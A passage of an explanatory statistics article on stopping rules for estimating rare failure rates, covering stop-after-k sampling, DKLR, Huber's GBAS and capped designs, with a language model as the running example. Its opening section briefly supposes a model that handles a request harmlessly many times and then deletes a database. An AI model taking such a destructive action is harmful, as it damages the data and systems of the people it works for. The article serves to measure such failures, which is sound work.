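# Stopping rules for estimating rare failure rates, and what dependence between trials does to their guarantees

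## Why a fixed number of trials cannot guarantee relative precision

A stopping rule is a rule for deciding, from the results so far, whether to run another trial. Statisticians use such rules when they cannot know beforehand how much data will be enough. This is the case when estimating a rare failure rate, where each trial takes time or money and the number needed depends on the rate being estimated.

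A *trial* is one attempt, which the tester scores as failure (1) or no failure (0). The *failure rate*, p, is the probability that a trial ends in failure, when all trials share one probability. The running example is a language model that fails about once in 1,000 trials, so p = 0.001. A language model usually draws each piece of its output at random from probabilities it computes as it goes, so it can handle the same request harmlessly hundreds of times and then delete a database. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, point out that if a billion people run such systems continuously, even a one-in-a-billion failure probability can produce many failures. At that scale, it is of little use to know that a failure can happen without knowing how often it does.

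### Absolute and relative error

If x of n trials fail, the obvious estimate of p is x/n. Its *absolute error* is the distance between the estimate and p, and its *relative error* is that distance divided by p. Before starting, the tester chooses ε, the largest acceptable relative error, and δ, the largest acceptable probability that the relative error exceeds ε. The confidence is 1 − δ. With ε = 50% and δ = 5%, the estimate for the running example must fall between 0.0005 and 0.0015 in at least 95% of repetitions of the whole test. With ε = 10%, the range narrows to 0.0009 to 0.0011. Because the tester doesn't know p, a procedure *guarantees* this precision only if it achieves it for every possible value of p.

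A fixed number of trials can easily guarantee a given absolute error. In *Guaranteed Monte Carlo Methods for Bernoulli Random Variables*, Jiang and Hickernell (2014) give a formula for the number of trials, ln(2/δ) divided by twice the square of the tolerance, that holds for every failure rate p. A tolerance of 0.01 at 95% confidence (δ = 0.05) requires 18,445 trials. *GAIL---Guaranteed Automatic Integration Library in MATLAB* (2015) documents software that implements the formula with a default tolerance of 0.01.

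At a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 that guarantee is worthless. Anyone can meet it by answering "zero" without running a single trial, because zero lies within 0.01 of 0.001. Nor does it help with planning. Suppose the estimate comes out at 0.001 and a company intends to run the model a million times. All that the tolerance promises is a true rate somewhere between 0 and 0.011, which means anything from no failures to 11,000. (The 18,445 trials would in fact contain about 18 failures and pin the rate down much better than this, but the guarantee takes no account of it.)

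A smaller absolute tolerance is still too coarse for lower rates. A tolerance of 0.0005, half the rate in the example, requires about 7.4 million trials by the same formula, but if the true rate is 1 in 100,000, that tolerance is fifty times the rate. McGrath and Burke (2021), in *Binomial confidence intervals for rare events*, work through a similar case with a tolerance of 0.0004 and 6 million trials. The resulting interval is needlessly narrow for a rate of 1 in 10, but for a rate of 1 in a million it runs from 0 to 0.000401, about 400 times the rate. A relative tolerance, such as "within 50%", avoids this because it scales with p.

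### Why no fixed n will do

The calculations from here on assume that trials are *independent*, meaning that the result of one trial does not change the probability that any other trial fails. Coin tosses are independent, and so are runs of a language model if each request is drawn in the same way and nothing carries over from earlier runs. The first guarantees for stopping rules all rest on this assumption, which can fail in practice. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026), which presents stopping rules for language-model evaluations, warns that the decision to stop may be unsound if test items are chosen based on earlier results or if the model drifts during the evaluation.

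Suppose the tester fixes the number of trials, n, in advance. If each trial fails independently with probability p, all n pass with probability (1 − p)^n. For n = 1,000, this probability is 37% when p is 1 in 1,000, 90% when p is 1 in 10,000, and 99% when p is 1 in 100,000. For any fixed n, it approaches 1 as p approaches zero.

If n trials produce no failures, the estimated failure rate is zero and the relative error is 100%, which exceeds any tolerance ε below 100%. This happens with probability (1 − p)^n, so the probability of exceeding the tolerance is at least that large. Whatever n and δ the tester chooses, that probability is greater than δ when p is small enough.

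Reporting some small positive number g instead of zero when n trials bring no failure does not solve the problem. For every p below g/(1 + ε), that report is too high by more than the tolerance, and as p falls toward zero, a test without failures becomes all but certain. No other way of computing the estimate avoids this, because at very low rates nearly every test yields the same n zeros, and one number cannot be within 50% of both 1 in a million and 1 in a billion. Gajek, Niemiro and Pokarowski (2013), in *Optimal Monte Carlo integration with fixed relative precision*, state more generally that if the quantity can lie arbitrarily close to zero, no estimator that uses a number of samples fixed in advance achieves a given relative precision in all cases. *Estimating odds and log odds with guaranteed accuracy* (2024) reports the same obstacle for the odds, p/(1 − p), with accuracy measured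 by the average squared error.

A fixed n does work for a tester who already has a good idea of p. The standard deviation of x/n is √(p(1 − p)/n). Dividing by p turns it into a relative figure, √((1 − p)/(np)), and for small p this is very nearly 1/√(np), where np is the expected number of failures. So relative precision depends on how many failures the tester sees, and the trials that pass contribute almost nothing to it. Setting 1.96 of these relative standard deviations equal to ε (1.96 being the normal distribution's figure for 95%) and solving for n gives

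n = 1.96² (1 − p) / (ε² p),

which is the formula that McGrath and Burke use for the simplest of the intervals they compare. For p = 1 in 1,000 it gives about 15,000 trials for a relative error of 50% and about 380,000 for 10%.

But the formula requires a value for p, which the tester does not yet know. McGrath and Burke call choosing an anticipated value an inherent practical challenge and suggest relying on past experience, such as a factory engineer's sense that defects are nearer 1 in 10,000 than 1 in 1,000. The table shows the effect of a wrong guess. A tester expects a rate of 1 in 1,000, wants a relative error of at most 50%, and runs 15,000 trials. The two middle columns follow from the binomial distribution, and the last gives the number of trials the formula requires for the true rate.

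| True failure rate | Chance of no failure in 15,000 trials | Chance that the estimate is within 50% of the true rate | Trials required by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | almost none | 95% | 15,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 22% | 59% | 150,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 86% | 0% | 1.5 million |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 98.5% | 0% | 15 million |

The zeros in the third column are exact. When the true failure rate is 1 in 100,000, even a single failure in 15,000 trials gives an estimate of 1 in 15,000, more than six times the true rate. No failures gives an estimate of zero, so every possible result is wrong by more than 50%.

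A pilot run of fixed length does not remove this circularity, because it too may end without a failure. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) tested language models with a tool that failed at random at preset rates, allowing at most 50 trials per cell (one combination of model, condition and rate). At the three lowest rates, 1 in 1,000, 1 in 2,000 and 1 in 10,000, none of the 90 cells recorded a failure. Even at 1 in 1,000, a run of 50 trials has a 95% chance of producing no failures. The experimenters knew the rates and did not need to estimate them, but someone who had only the results from one of these cells could not have distinguished a rate of 1 in 1,000 from one ten times lower.

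A fixed n could guarantee relative precision if p had a known lower bound. A tester who is certain that the rate is no lower than 1 in 100,000 can run 1.5 million trials and be reasonably safe for every rate above that bound. But if the rate is actually 1 in 1,000, about 99% of those trials are unnecessary. It is also hard to see how a tester could be certain of a lower bound for a new system that has never failed in testing.

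### Waiting for failures

The tester can avoid this problem by fixing the number of failures instead of the number of trials. Under the *stop-after-k rule*, the tester runs trials until the k-th failure. The number of trials this takes, N, is k/p on average. The tester doesn't need to guess p beforehand, because the test tends to run longer when failures are rarer. For example, waiting for ten failures takes 10,000 trials on average when the failure rate is 1 in 1,000, and 100,000 when it is 1 in 10,000.

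Waiting for k failures also lengthens the test by the right amount as p falls. The number of trials, N, has mean k/p and standard deviation √(k(1 − p))/p, so its relative standard deviation is √((1 − p)/k). For a fixed n, the corresponding expression is √((1 − p)/(np)), which grows as p falls because the expected number of failures, np, shrinks. Waiting for failures replaces np with k, which the tester chooses. For rare failures 1 − p is practically 1, so the relative spread of N is about 1/√k at every rate, and an estimate of roughly k/N has the same relative spread when k is not too small. A k chosen from ε and δ alone can therefore serve for all values of p. Jiang and Hickernell expected that any algorithm with a relative tolerance would have to find at least a lower bound on p, but waiting for failures works without one.

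The tester no longer has to know p in advance, but measuring rare failures still takes many trials. A test for a rate of 1 in a million takes about a thousand times as many trials as a test for 1 in 1,000. A tester who had known p could have fixed n at about k/p and seen about the same number of failures. If p is exactly zero, the test never ends, so testers usually add a *cap*, the largest number of trials they will run whatever the results.

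The idea goes back to the geneticist J. B. S. Haldane's work on counting blood cells. Haldane (1945), in *A Labour-saving Method of Sampling*, observed that estimating the frequency p of a cell type with a standard error of 10% of its value requires a sample containing 100(1 − p) cells of that type, or about 100 if the type is rare. The total number of cells to count therefore depends on p, and one cannot choose it in advance without a rough idea of p. Counting 1,000 corpuscles gives 20 ± 1.3% for a common type, which is more precise than many purposes need, and 1 ± 0.31% for a rare one, which does not differ significantly from an estimate of 2%. A note in *Nature* a few months later, *Inverse Statistical Variates* (1945), describes Haldane's method as stopping the count once a fixed number of cells of the type in question has been recorded. Statisticians now call this inverse binomial sampling,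 because ordinary binomial sampling fixes the sample size and lets the number of cells of that type vary, while Haldane's method does the reverse.

Rules of this kind have since been used in Monte Carlo simulation, where a computer imitates a system many times with random inputs and averages the results. Engineers use such simulations to estimate how likely a structure or a network is to fail, and Gajek and colleagues name the simulation of rare events as their main reason for studying relative precision. The theory suits this setting well because the person running the simulation can produce independent trials at will. In the June 2026 version of *Stopping rules for Monte Carlo methods*, Wu and Kawai survey the many rules developed for these simulations, most of them for independent trials.

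Clinical trials of rare side effects face the same difficulty, with patients in place of simulations. Heimann, Von Tress and Gasparini (2014), in *Exact and Asymptotic Inference in Clinical Trials with Small Event Rates*, describe a planned trial in cataract surgery, after which roughly 1 patient in 1,000 develops endophthalmitis, a serious eye infection. The question was whether injecting an antibiotic would halve that rate. The design fixes the number of infections at 94 across both groups and leaves open the number of patients, which they expected to be about 100,000 to 120,000. (Their own assumptions, with 60% of patients receiving the antibiotic, imply a combined rate of 0.07%, which would require nearer 134,000 patients.) The trial compares two groups rather than estimating a single rate, but the reason for counting infections is Haldane's. Infections might well be rarer under the controlled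 conditions of a trial than in ordinary practice, and a trial with a fixed enrolment could then treat more than 100,000 people and end with too few cases to answer its question.

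## Choosing how many failures to wait for

The tester must set k, the stop-after-k rule's only parameter, before the first trial. A larger k gives a more precise estimate but a longer test, so the tester wants the smallest k that guarantees the chosen ε and δ.

### Why precision depends on k

The wait for one failure follows the geometric distribution. The first failure comes at trial i with probability (1 − p)^(i − 1) · p, because i − 1 trials have to pass before one fails. This wait has mean 1/p and variance (1 − p)/p². If the trials are independent, the wait starts over after every failure, so N is the sum of k such waits. Their means sum to k/p and their variances to k(1 − p)/p², so the relative standard deviation of N is √((1 − p)/k), or about 1/√k for small p.

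The wait for a single failure gives a poor estimate of p, because its standard deviation is almost as large as its mean. In the running example, the first failure comes after 1,000 trials on average, but it has a 10% chance of coming within the first 105 trials and a 10% chance of taking more than 2,300. The standard deviation of N falls to about 15% of its mean when we wait for 42 failures, and to about 5% when we wait for 388.

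Setting 1.96 relative standard deviations equal to ε gives a rough answer of k = (1.96/ε)², which is about 16 failures for a relative error of 50% and 385 for 10%. But N is only approximately normal, and the approximation is poor when k is as small as 16 because the distribution of a sum of so few waits is noticeably skewed. Proven thresholds range from just above these figures to about four times as high.

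### From the estimate to a count of failures

The difficulty in proving anything about the estimate k/N is that N is random and sits in the denominator. Gajek and colleagues get round this with a change of viewpoint. The estimate is too high, meaning at least (1 + ε)p, exactly when N is at most k/((1 + ε)p). Call that number, rounded down, m. Then the following three statements describe the same event:

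- the estimate k/N is too high by a fraction ε or more;
- the k-th failure has come by trial m;
- the first m trials contain at least k failures.

The last statement concerns a fixed number of trials, so its probability is an ordinary binomial tail. With k = 42, p = 0.001 and ε = 50%, m is 28,000. The estimate is too high if the first 28,000 trials contain 42 or more failures, when the expected number is 28. It is too low if the first 84,000 trials contain at most 41 failures, when the expected number is 84.

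The tester can't calculate these tails without knowing p, but can bound them by something that doesn't contain p. Let S be the number of failures in the first m trials, and consider (1 + ε)^S, a quantity that starts at 1 and grows by a factor of 1 + ε with each failure. Every trial multiplies its average by 1 + εp, so after m trials the average is (1 + εp)^m, which is at most e^(εpm). A quantity that is never negative reaches a level B with probability at most its average divided by B (Markov's inequality). Taking B = (1 + ε)^k gives

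P(at least k failures in m trials) ≤ e^(εpm) / (1 + ε)^k.

Now pm is at most k/(1 + ε), by the choice of m. Putting that in removes p altogether:

P(estimate too high) ≤ exp(−k · g(ε)), where g(x) = ln(1 + x) − x/(1 + x).

For the other side, the tester uses (1 − ε)^S, which shrinks with each failure, and takes m to be k/((1 − ε)p) rounded down. The same steps lead to

P(estimate too low) ≤ exp(−k · g(−ε)).

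Rounding m down weakens this second bound by a factor of at most e^(εp), but "fewer than k failures" means at most k − 1, and the one missing failure contributes a factor of 1 − ε, which more than offsets the loss. Gajek and colleagues give a longer proof. It starts from a sharper inequality of Hoeffding's and shows that the resulting bound is weakest as p approaches zero, so a k large enough for vanishingly rare failures is large enough for all rates. The proof also covers trials with scores between 0 and 1, and it requires less than full independence, which matters when earlier trials affect later ones.

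### Two thresholds from inequalities

The tester can now add the two bounds and choose k so that the sum is no more than δ. Gajek and colleagues write r for the threshold and solve

exp(−r · g(ε)) + exp(−r · g(−ε)) = δ.

The left side falls steadily as r grows, so bisection finds the solution in a few lines of code. At δ = 5%, rounding up gives 752 failures for a relative error of 10%, 198 for 20% and 42 for 50%. For k = 42 the two terms are 4.8% and about three in a million, so nearly all of the permitted error probability is for overestimating p.

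The required number of failures grows much faster with precision than with confidence. For small ε, g(ε) is close to ε²/2, so the threshold is roughly 2 ln(2/δ)/ε². Making ε ten times smaller multiplies k by about a hundred, whereas δ enters only through a logarithm. In Gajek and colleagues' table, lowering δ from 5% to 0.01% at ε = 10% raises r from 751 to 2,106, while lowering ε from 10% to 1% at δ = 5% raises it from 751 to about 73,800.

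(They also treat a weaker demand, that the root-mean-square relative error be at most ε, with no promise about how often larger errors occur. At 10% their proof requires 214 failures. Haldane's formula for a standard error of that size gives about 100, but it is an approximation.)

Chen (2007), in *Inverse Sampling for Nonasymptotic Sequential Estimation of Bounded Variable Means*, had already derived the same equation for pass/fail trials. Chen also shows that any k above ln(2/δ)/g(ε) is enough, so testers can choose k without solving the equation. This formula gives 839 failures for ε = 10% and 52 for ε = 50%, somewhat more than the equation requires.

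The first exact solution of the problem is older. Gajek and colleagues trace it to Dagum, Karp, Luby and Ross, who gave it in 1995 and whose journal article appeared in 2000. Their rule, usually abbreviated DKLR, waits until the number of failures reaches

1 + (1 + ε) · 4(e − 2) · ln(2/δ) / ε².

At δ = 5%, this means 1,167 failures for a relative error of 10%, 319 for 20% and 65 for 50%. The constant 4(e − 2) is about 2.87, compared with 2 in the approximation above. It comes from the inequality used in the analysis, and the problem itself doesn't require it.

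The DKLR proof was also incomplete. DKLR showed that the estimate is too high with probability at most δ/2 and wrote that the argument for "too low" was similar. Chen found that this second half fails because of rounding. It requires a whole number of trials, L, that meets two conditions. First, whenever the estimate is too low, the number of failures up to trial L must be below the threshold, which forces L to be k/((1 − ε)p) rounded down. Second, the shortfall per trial at L must be at least εp, which forces L to be the same number rounded up. No L meets both conditions unless k/((1 − ε)p) is a whole number. The guarantee still holds for the DKLR threshold, because Chen proves by another route that a smaller one is sufficient. A tester who has used the older rule has therefore run more trials than necessary.

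The inequalities require more failures than necessary. For k = 42 and rare failures, the binomial tails come to about 0.8%, against the 5% that the tester was prepared to accept. The weighting argument replaces a tail with an upper bound, which keeps the argument simple but roughly doubles the number of failures at δ = 5%. The excess is proportionally smaller at stricter levels. For δ = 0.01% and ε = 10%, the normal approximation suggests about 1,514 failures, so the 2,106 in the table is only about 40% higher.

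### Huber's scheme with random times

A tester could avoid the loss by calculating the error probability exactly. This is awkward for k/N because the error probability depends on p: pN can only take the values pk, p(k + 1), p(k + 2) and so on, which are p apart. In *An unbiased estimate for the probability of heads on a coin*, Huber (2013) removes this dependence by adding some randomness to the estimate. The method, called the Gamma Bernoulli approximation scheme (GBAS), takes k as its input and works as follows.

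1. Set a failure count S and a clock R to zero.
2. Run one trial, and let X be 1 if it fails and 0 if it passes.
3. Draw a random time A from the exponential distribution with mean 1, independently of the trial's result. (Such a time exceeds a with probability e^(−a).)
4. Add X to S and A to R.
5. If S is less than k, go back to step 2.
6. Return (k − 1)/R as the estimate of p.

The random times stand in for the number of trials and are unrelated to how long a trial takes on a computer. Each adds 1 to the clock on average, so R will be close to N, and the estimate will be close to (k − 1)/N.

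To see why this helps, suppose the trials happen at random times, one per unit of time on average. In a very short interval of length h, a trial happens with probability about h, and a failure with probability about ph. The failures therefore also happen at random times, at an average rate of p per unit of time, so the time between consecutive failures has an exponential distribution with mean 1/p. Huber proves that this holds exactly for every p.

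Multiplying an exponential time by a constant gives another exponential time with a different mean, a property that whole numbers of trials lack. Multiplying the time between failures by p gives a time with mean 1, so pR is a sum of k independent exponential times with mean 1. This sum has a gamma distribution that doesn't depend on p. The estimate divided by the true rate is (k − 1)/(pR), so the distribution of the relative error doesn't depend on p either, and is the same for a failure rate of 1 in 10 as for 1 in 10 million.

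The relative error exceeds ε when pR falls below (k − 1)/(1 + ε) or rises above (k − 1)/(1 − ε), and standard software can compute the probability of each for any k. The tester takes the smallest k for which the two probabilities add up to no more than δ. The estimate has k − 1 in its numerator because this makes its average exactly p, while k would make the average slightly too high.

For ε = 10% and δ = 5%, waiting for 385 failures is enough. A direct calculation of the gamma probabilities gives an error probability of 4.98%. Huber gives 388 as the smallest k, which also meets the guarantee, but one of Huber's own tables corresponds to 385. The same calculation gives 97 failures for ε = 20% and 17 for ε = 50%. All three numbers are close to what the normal approximation suggests, but the guarantee holds exactly for them.

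Huber also offers a formula that avoids the numerical search. For ε below 3/4, it is enough that

k ≥ 2 ln(2/δ) / (ε² (1 − 4ε/3)).

Theorem 1 of the 2013 preprint misprints this formula, with an extra factor of 1/p and 14/3 in place of 4/3. Lemma 6 has the usable form. At ε = 10% and δ = 5% the formula gives 852 failures, more than twice what the exact calculation needs, because it too relies on a tail inequality. The formula is useful for seeing how the required number of failures grows, but the exact calculation is better for choosing that number.

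A minor drawback of GBAS is that two people who analyse the same trial results will get slightly different estimates, because they draw different random times. The difference hardly matters when failures are rare. With 388 failures at a rate of 1 in 1,000, the sum contains about 388,000 random times, and R typically differs from N by about 0.16%, which is small compared with a tolerance of 10%.

If the random times make so little difference, a tester may wonder whether to leave them out and keep the small k. *Estimation of a probability with optimum guaranteed confidence in inverse binomial sampling* (2008) fixes k and derives the highest confidence that any estimate based on waiting for k failures can guarantee for all p, rather than fixing the confidence and looking for k. It then constructs estimates that reach this maximum when p is small enough and, under certain conditions on the tolerance,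 for every p. Chen has another method for testers who know a range that must contain p. For the plain estimates k/N and (k − 1)/(N − 1), the chance of staying within tolerance is lowest either at an end of the range or at one of a list of points known in advance. A computer can check all these points to find the smallest k that gives the required confidence throughout the range.

In some tests, each trial gets a score from 0 to 1, such as a grader's rating of the harm done, instead of a failure or pass. The goal is then to estimate the average score. Under DKLR and the rule of Gajek and colleagues, the tester adds up the scores until the total reaches the threshold. GBAS needs trials that fail or pass, but Huber points out that a tester can always convert scores into failures and passes. For each trial, the tester draws a random number uniformly between 0 and 1 and records a failure if the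 number is no larger than the score. A score of 0.3 becomes a failure 30% of the time, so the failure rate equals the average score.

### What the thresholds cost

The table gives the expected number of trials, k/p, for each threshold at 95% confidence. "Tail bounds" refers to the equation that both Chen and Gajek et al. solve.

| Relative error | Threshold | Failures, k | Expected trials at 1 in 1,000 | Expected trials at 1 in 100,000 |
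|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | DKLR | 65 | 65,000 | 6.5 million |
| 50% | Tail bounds | 42 | 42,000 | 4.2 million |
| 50% | GBAS | 17 | 17,000 | 1.7 million |
| 20% | DKLR | 319 | 319,000 | 31.9 million |
| 20% | Tail bounds | 198 | 198,000 | 19.8 million |
| 20% | GBAS | 97 | 97,000 | 9.7 million |
| 10% | DKLR | 1,167 | 1.17 million | 117 million |
| 10% | Tail bounds | 752 | 752,000 | 75.2 million |
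| 10% | GBAS | 388 | 388,000 | 38.8 million |

If a trial takes ten seconds and the tester runs one at a time, 42,000 trials take about five days and 388,000 take about 45. At a failure rate of 1 in 100,000, the same two tests take 16 months and 12 years. Most testers of rare failures therefore have to settle for a tolerance nearer 50% than 10%, or run many trials at once.

For a tolerance of 50%, the running example uses k = 42. GBAS would need about 25,000 fewer trials at a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, but with 42 failures the tester can report the plain ratio k/N, without drawing random times, and the guarantee rests on the weaker assumption that Gajek and colleagues make. For a tolerance of 10%, avoiding GBAS would take 364,000 extra trials, so the running example uses GBAS with k = 388.

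### How close these rules come to the best possible

A stopping rule can be compared with a hypothetical tester who knows p, uses it to fix the number of trials in advance, and then estimates p from the results as if it were unknown. The comparison shows how many extra trials are needed when p is unknown. Huber makes it for ε = 10% and δ = 5%. At p = 0.05, GBAS needs 7,700 trials on average and the tester who knows p needs 7,299, while DKLR needs 23,340. At p = 0.01, the figures are 38,500 for GBAS and 37,550 for the tester who knows p.

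The difference is about 5% at the first rate and 2.5% at the second. Part of it comes from the random times. GBAS replaces the number of trials between failures, which has a standard deviation of √(1 − p)/p, with an exponential time, which has a standard deviation of 1/p. This raises the number of trials GBAS needs by a factor of about 1/(1 − p). The increase is about 5% at p = 0.05, 1% at p = 0.01 and 0.1% at p = 0.001. The rest of the difference remains as p approaches zero, because the informed tester then needs about 375.5/p trials and GBAS, with k = 385, needs 385/p, which is about 2.5% more.

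Gajek and colleagues run a similar comparison for their own rule, with a tester who knows p but must prove the guarantee with the same kind of inequality. At ε = 10%, δ = 5% and p = 0.001, that tester needs 98% as many trials as the rule does. Not knowing p in advance therefore adds few trials under either rule. The choice between an inequality and an exact calculation has a much larger effect, changing the number of trials by a factor of about two.

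These comparisons leave open whether a quite different stopping rule could do better. Mathematicians have answered this by proving lower bounds on the number of trials, which apply to every rule that meets the guarantee, whatever its criterion for stopping. Gajek and colleagues argue roughly as follows. For any rate p, consider two nearby rates, p/(1 + ε) just below it and p/(1 − ε) just above. With probability at least 1 − δ, a rule that meets the guarantee will give an estimate below p if the true rate is the lower one, and an estimate of p or more if it is the higher one. (Whether the estimate may equal the limit of the tolerance doesn't affect the argument.) The rule can therefore be used to tell the two rates apart, with a small chance of error either way. But the rates are close together, and when failures are rare each trial provides very little evidence about which is the true one,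 an amount proportional to p. Collecting enough evidence therefore takes a number of trials proportional to 1/p under any stopping rule that meets the guarantee.

Worked out in full, the argument says that as p approaches zero the expected number of trials must be at least

(L + 1 − √(2L + 1)) / (p · g(−ε)), where L = ln(1/(2δ)).

For ε = 10% and δ = 5%, the lower bound on the average number of trials is about 163/p, while GBAS averages 388/p. As ε and δ both shrink, the ratio between the lower bound and the average for the paper's own rule approaches 1, so for very demanding guarantees the stop-after-k rule is as good as any rule can be. The bound is much less informative at looser settings. For ε = 50% and δ = 5% it is only about 3/p, too low to show whether any rule could beat stopping after 17 failures.

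Huber has a lower bound too, for rules that work for all p up to 1/2:

(1/5)(1 + 2ε)(1 − δ) ln((2 − δ)/δ) / (ε² p).

It is about 84/p at the 10% setting. The constant of 1/5 improves on about 0.034 in the article by Dagum and co-authors, but it still leaves a gap of a factor of ten to the 2 in Huber's upper bound when ε and δ are small. Huber suspected, on the strength of the normal approximation, that 2 was the right constant, and the result of Gajek and colleagues supports this. (Wu and Kawai present Huber's expression as an upper limit on the length of a GBAS run when p is at most 1/2. A tester who planned by it would expect a test several times shorter than the real one.)

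A tester can do clearly better than GBAS only when failures are common. *Tight relative estimation in the mean of Bernoulli random variables* (Huber, 2022) gives a two-stage test that recovers most of the lost factor of 1 − p. In the first stage, the tester runs GBAS with the looser tolerance √ε and half of the permitted error probability, then uses the resulting rough estimate to set a lower limit on p. In the second stage, the tester drops the random times, uses the exact distribution of N to compute how many failures are enough for every rate above that limit, waits for that many new failures, and estimates p from them.

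At p = 0.9, with ε = 1% and δ = one in a million, the two-stage test needs 68,716 of the outcomes being counted, while GBAS needs 239,268. At p = 0.1, with ε = 10% and δ = 1%, the two-stage test needs slightly more, 671 against 661. Removing the factor of 1 − p can make a test at most 1/(1 − p) times as fast. For a language model that fails once in 1,000 trials, this saves at most 0.1% of the trials, far fewer than the first stage adds.

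## Setting a limit on the number of attempts

A tester who waits for k failures doesn't know how long the test will last, and few testers can accept an open-ended cost. *Knowing When to Stop* notes that a suite of 200 tasks, with 1,000 items each and five attempts per item, takes a million calls for a single model, and that one task in some tests of tool-using models can cost hundreds of dollars. Almost all practitioners therefore set a maximum sample size, as *A Theory of Truncated Inverse Sampling* (Chen, 2008) observes, but most of the theory of waiting for failures assumes no maximum.

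Capping the number of trials at M removes the guarantee on relative error for very low rates, because the test then has the same weakness as one with a fixed number of trials. The tester must therefore decide which rates the guarantee should cover.

### The two endings

A test capped at M trials stops at the k-th failure if that failure occurs by trial M. Otherwise, it stops after trial M with j < k failures and is *unfinished*.

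The natural estimate is the number of failures divided by the number of trials, which is k/N for a test that reaches k failures and j/M for one that reaches the limit of M trials with only j failures. Chen shows that having two possible endings makes the error probabilities no harder to calculate. For any value z of at least k/M, the estimate is at least z exactly when the first k/z trials (rounded down) contain at least k failures. For z below k/M, the estimate is at least z exactly when a full run of M trials would contain at least Mz failures. The probabilities of both events are ordinary binomial tails. Chen also proves that the average number of trials is less than M and less than k/p, which is the average without a limit.

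### Choosing the cap

The tester starts from the smallest rate that the test must measure well, p_min, and chooses an acceptable chance of ending short at that rate. The cap is the M for which fewer than k failures in M trials has that probability. For k = 42, a smallest rate of 1 in 1,000 and a 5% chance of ending short, M is about 53,200. Standard software can find it from the binomial distribution, and for rare failures a good approximation is

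M ≈ (k + 1.645√k + 0.6) / p_min,

where 1.645 is the value that a normal variable exceeds 5% of the time, and 0.6 corrects for skewness. For a 1% chance, the two constants become 2.33 and 1.5.

| Failures, k | Smallest rate | Expected trials at that rate | Cap for a 5% chance of ending short | Cap for a 1% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 1 in 1,000 | 42,000 | 53,200 | 58,500 |
| 42 | 1 in 100,000 | 4.2 million | 5.32 million | 5.85 million |
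| 388 | 1 in 1,000 | 388,000 | 421,000 | 435,000 |
| 388 | 1 in 100,000 | 38.8 million | 42.1 million | 43.5 million |

A cap equal to the expected number of trials is too low. With k = 42 and a cap of 42,000, about 48% of tests at a rate of 1 in 1,000 would reach the cap before the 42nd failure. The safety margin above the expected number is 27% for 42 failures but less than 9% for 388, because the relative spread of N shrinks as k grows. The tester has to plan for the full cap but will often run far fewer trials. If the true rate is 1 in 100, for example, the 42nd failure occurs after about 4,200 trials.

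An unfinished test can still give a precise estimate. The next table follows from Chen's result, with k = 42, a cap of 53,200 attempts, and j/M as the estimate for unfinished tests.

| True failure rate | Chance of ending short | Chance that the estimate is within 50% of the true rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 5% | 99% |
| 1 in 2,000 | 99.6% | 99% |
| 1 in 10,000 | almost certain | 73% |
| 1 in 100,000 | almost certain | 0% |

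At a failure rate of 0.0005 (1 in 2,000), a full run contains about 27 failures on average. This is fewer than the 42 needed to finish the test, but it is enough for a tolerance of 50% because the threshold of 42 is cautious. The chance of staying within 50% remains above 95% down to a rate of about 0.0003, where a full run contains about 16 failures on average, and falls at lower rates.

Some testers will want to count every unfinished test as a failed measurement, for instance because they have promised a client 42 recorded failures. Their total risk is the chance of reaching the cap before the test is finished plus the chance of an estimate outside the tolerance. At a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, these are 5% and about 0.8%, which together slightly exceed the permitted 5%. Raising the cap to 54,000 attempts brings the total below 5%.

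### A promise that covers every rate

Instead of limiting the guarantee to rates above p_min, the tester can weaken it. Chen (2019), in *Probability Estimation with Truncated Inverse Binomial Sampling*, gives a capped rule with a mixed promise: with probability greater than 1 − δ, either the absolute error is below α or the relative error is below β. The tester chooses both tolerances and computes

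L = β ln(2/δ) / (α · [(1 + β) ln(1 + β) − β]) and W = (α/β + α) · L.

The test stops when the number of trials exceeds L or the number of failures exceeds W, and the estimate is failures divided by trials. The proof requires α to be smaller than β, and α/β + α/2 to be at most 1/2, conditions that are easily met when failures are rare. Substituting L into the formula for W cancels α, so the failure threshold depends only on β and δ. It equals the simple formula that Chen had earlier proved sufficient for tests without a cap. Halving the absolute tolerance α therefore doubles the cap L but leaves W unchanged.

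For β = 50%, α = 0.0005 and δ = 5%, L is about 34,094 and W is about 51.1, so the test ends at the 52nd failure or after 34,095 trials, whichever comes first. The two tolerances are equal when the true rate is α/β, which is 1 in 1,000 here. For higher rates the estimate must be within 50% of the true rate, and for lower rates it must be within 0.0005. So a tester who wants relative precision for rates down to p_min can set α to β times p_min.

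This cap is well below 53,200, although both designs offer a tolerance of 50% at 1 in 1,000, because Chen's guarantee doesn't require the test to finish. At that rate, 34,095 trials contain about 34 failures, so more than 99% of tests run to the cap, and 34 failures are enough for a tolerance of 50%. For β = 10%, the formulas give 839 failures and a cap of about 762,000 trials, compared with 388 failures and 421,000 trials in the table above. They give larger numbers because they again rely on tail inequalities. Chen's 2008 article describes a computer search that can lower both the number of failures and the cap by checking the exact binomial tails at a finite list of rates.

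Chen compares the mixed promise with a purely absolute one. Estimating a probability to within one in a million at 99.9% confidence takes 3.8 trillion trials by the usual formula for absolute error. Also accepting estimates within 10% of the true probability reduces this by a factor of roughly 25,000, to about 157 million. Nearly all of this saving comes from the weaker promise, since Chen also proves that a fixed number of trials just above L satisfies it. The failure threshold saves further trials only when failures are fairly common. At a failure rate of 1 in 100, sampling stops at the 52nd failure, after about 5,200 trials instead of 34,095.

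The mixed promise is enough when every rate below α/β would lead to the same decision. A company that will release a model at any rate well below 1 in 1,000 doesn't need to know whether the rate is 1 in 10,000 or 1 in a million. But if people will run the model a billion times, the first rate means about 100,000 failures and the second about 1,000, and an estimate of zero would satisfy the promise in both cases. To distinguish such rates, the tester needs a smaller α. Relative precision for rates down to 1 in 100,000 requires a cap of about 3.4 million trials.

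Rules that rely on absolute precision alone can stop far too early for such purposes. The software described in *Knowing When to Stop* ends sampling once the interval around an estimate is narrower than a set width, which was 0.05 in its validation tests. To avoid missing rare successes, it multiplies the interval's width by five before the comparison when the estimated rate is below 1%, so the interval must then be narrower than 0.01. This precaution is sensible for finding out whether a model can sometimes do a task, but 0.01 is still ten times the failure rate in the running example.

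### Upper bounds from unfinished tests

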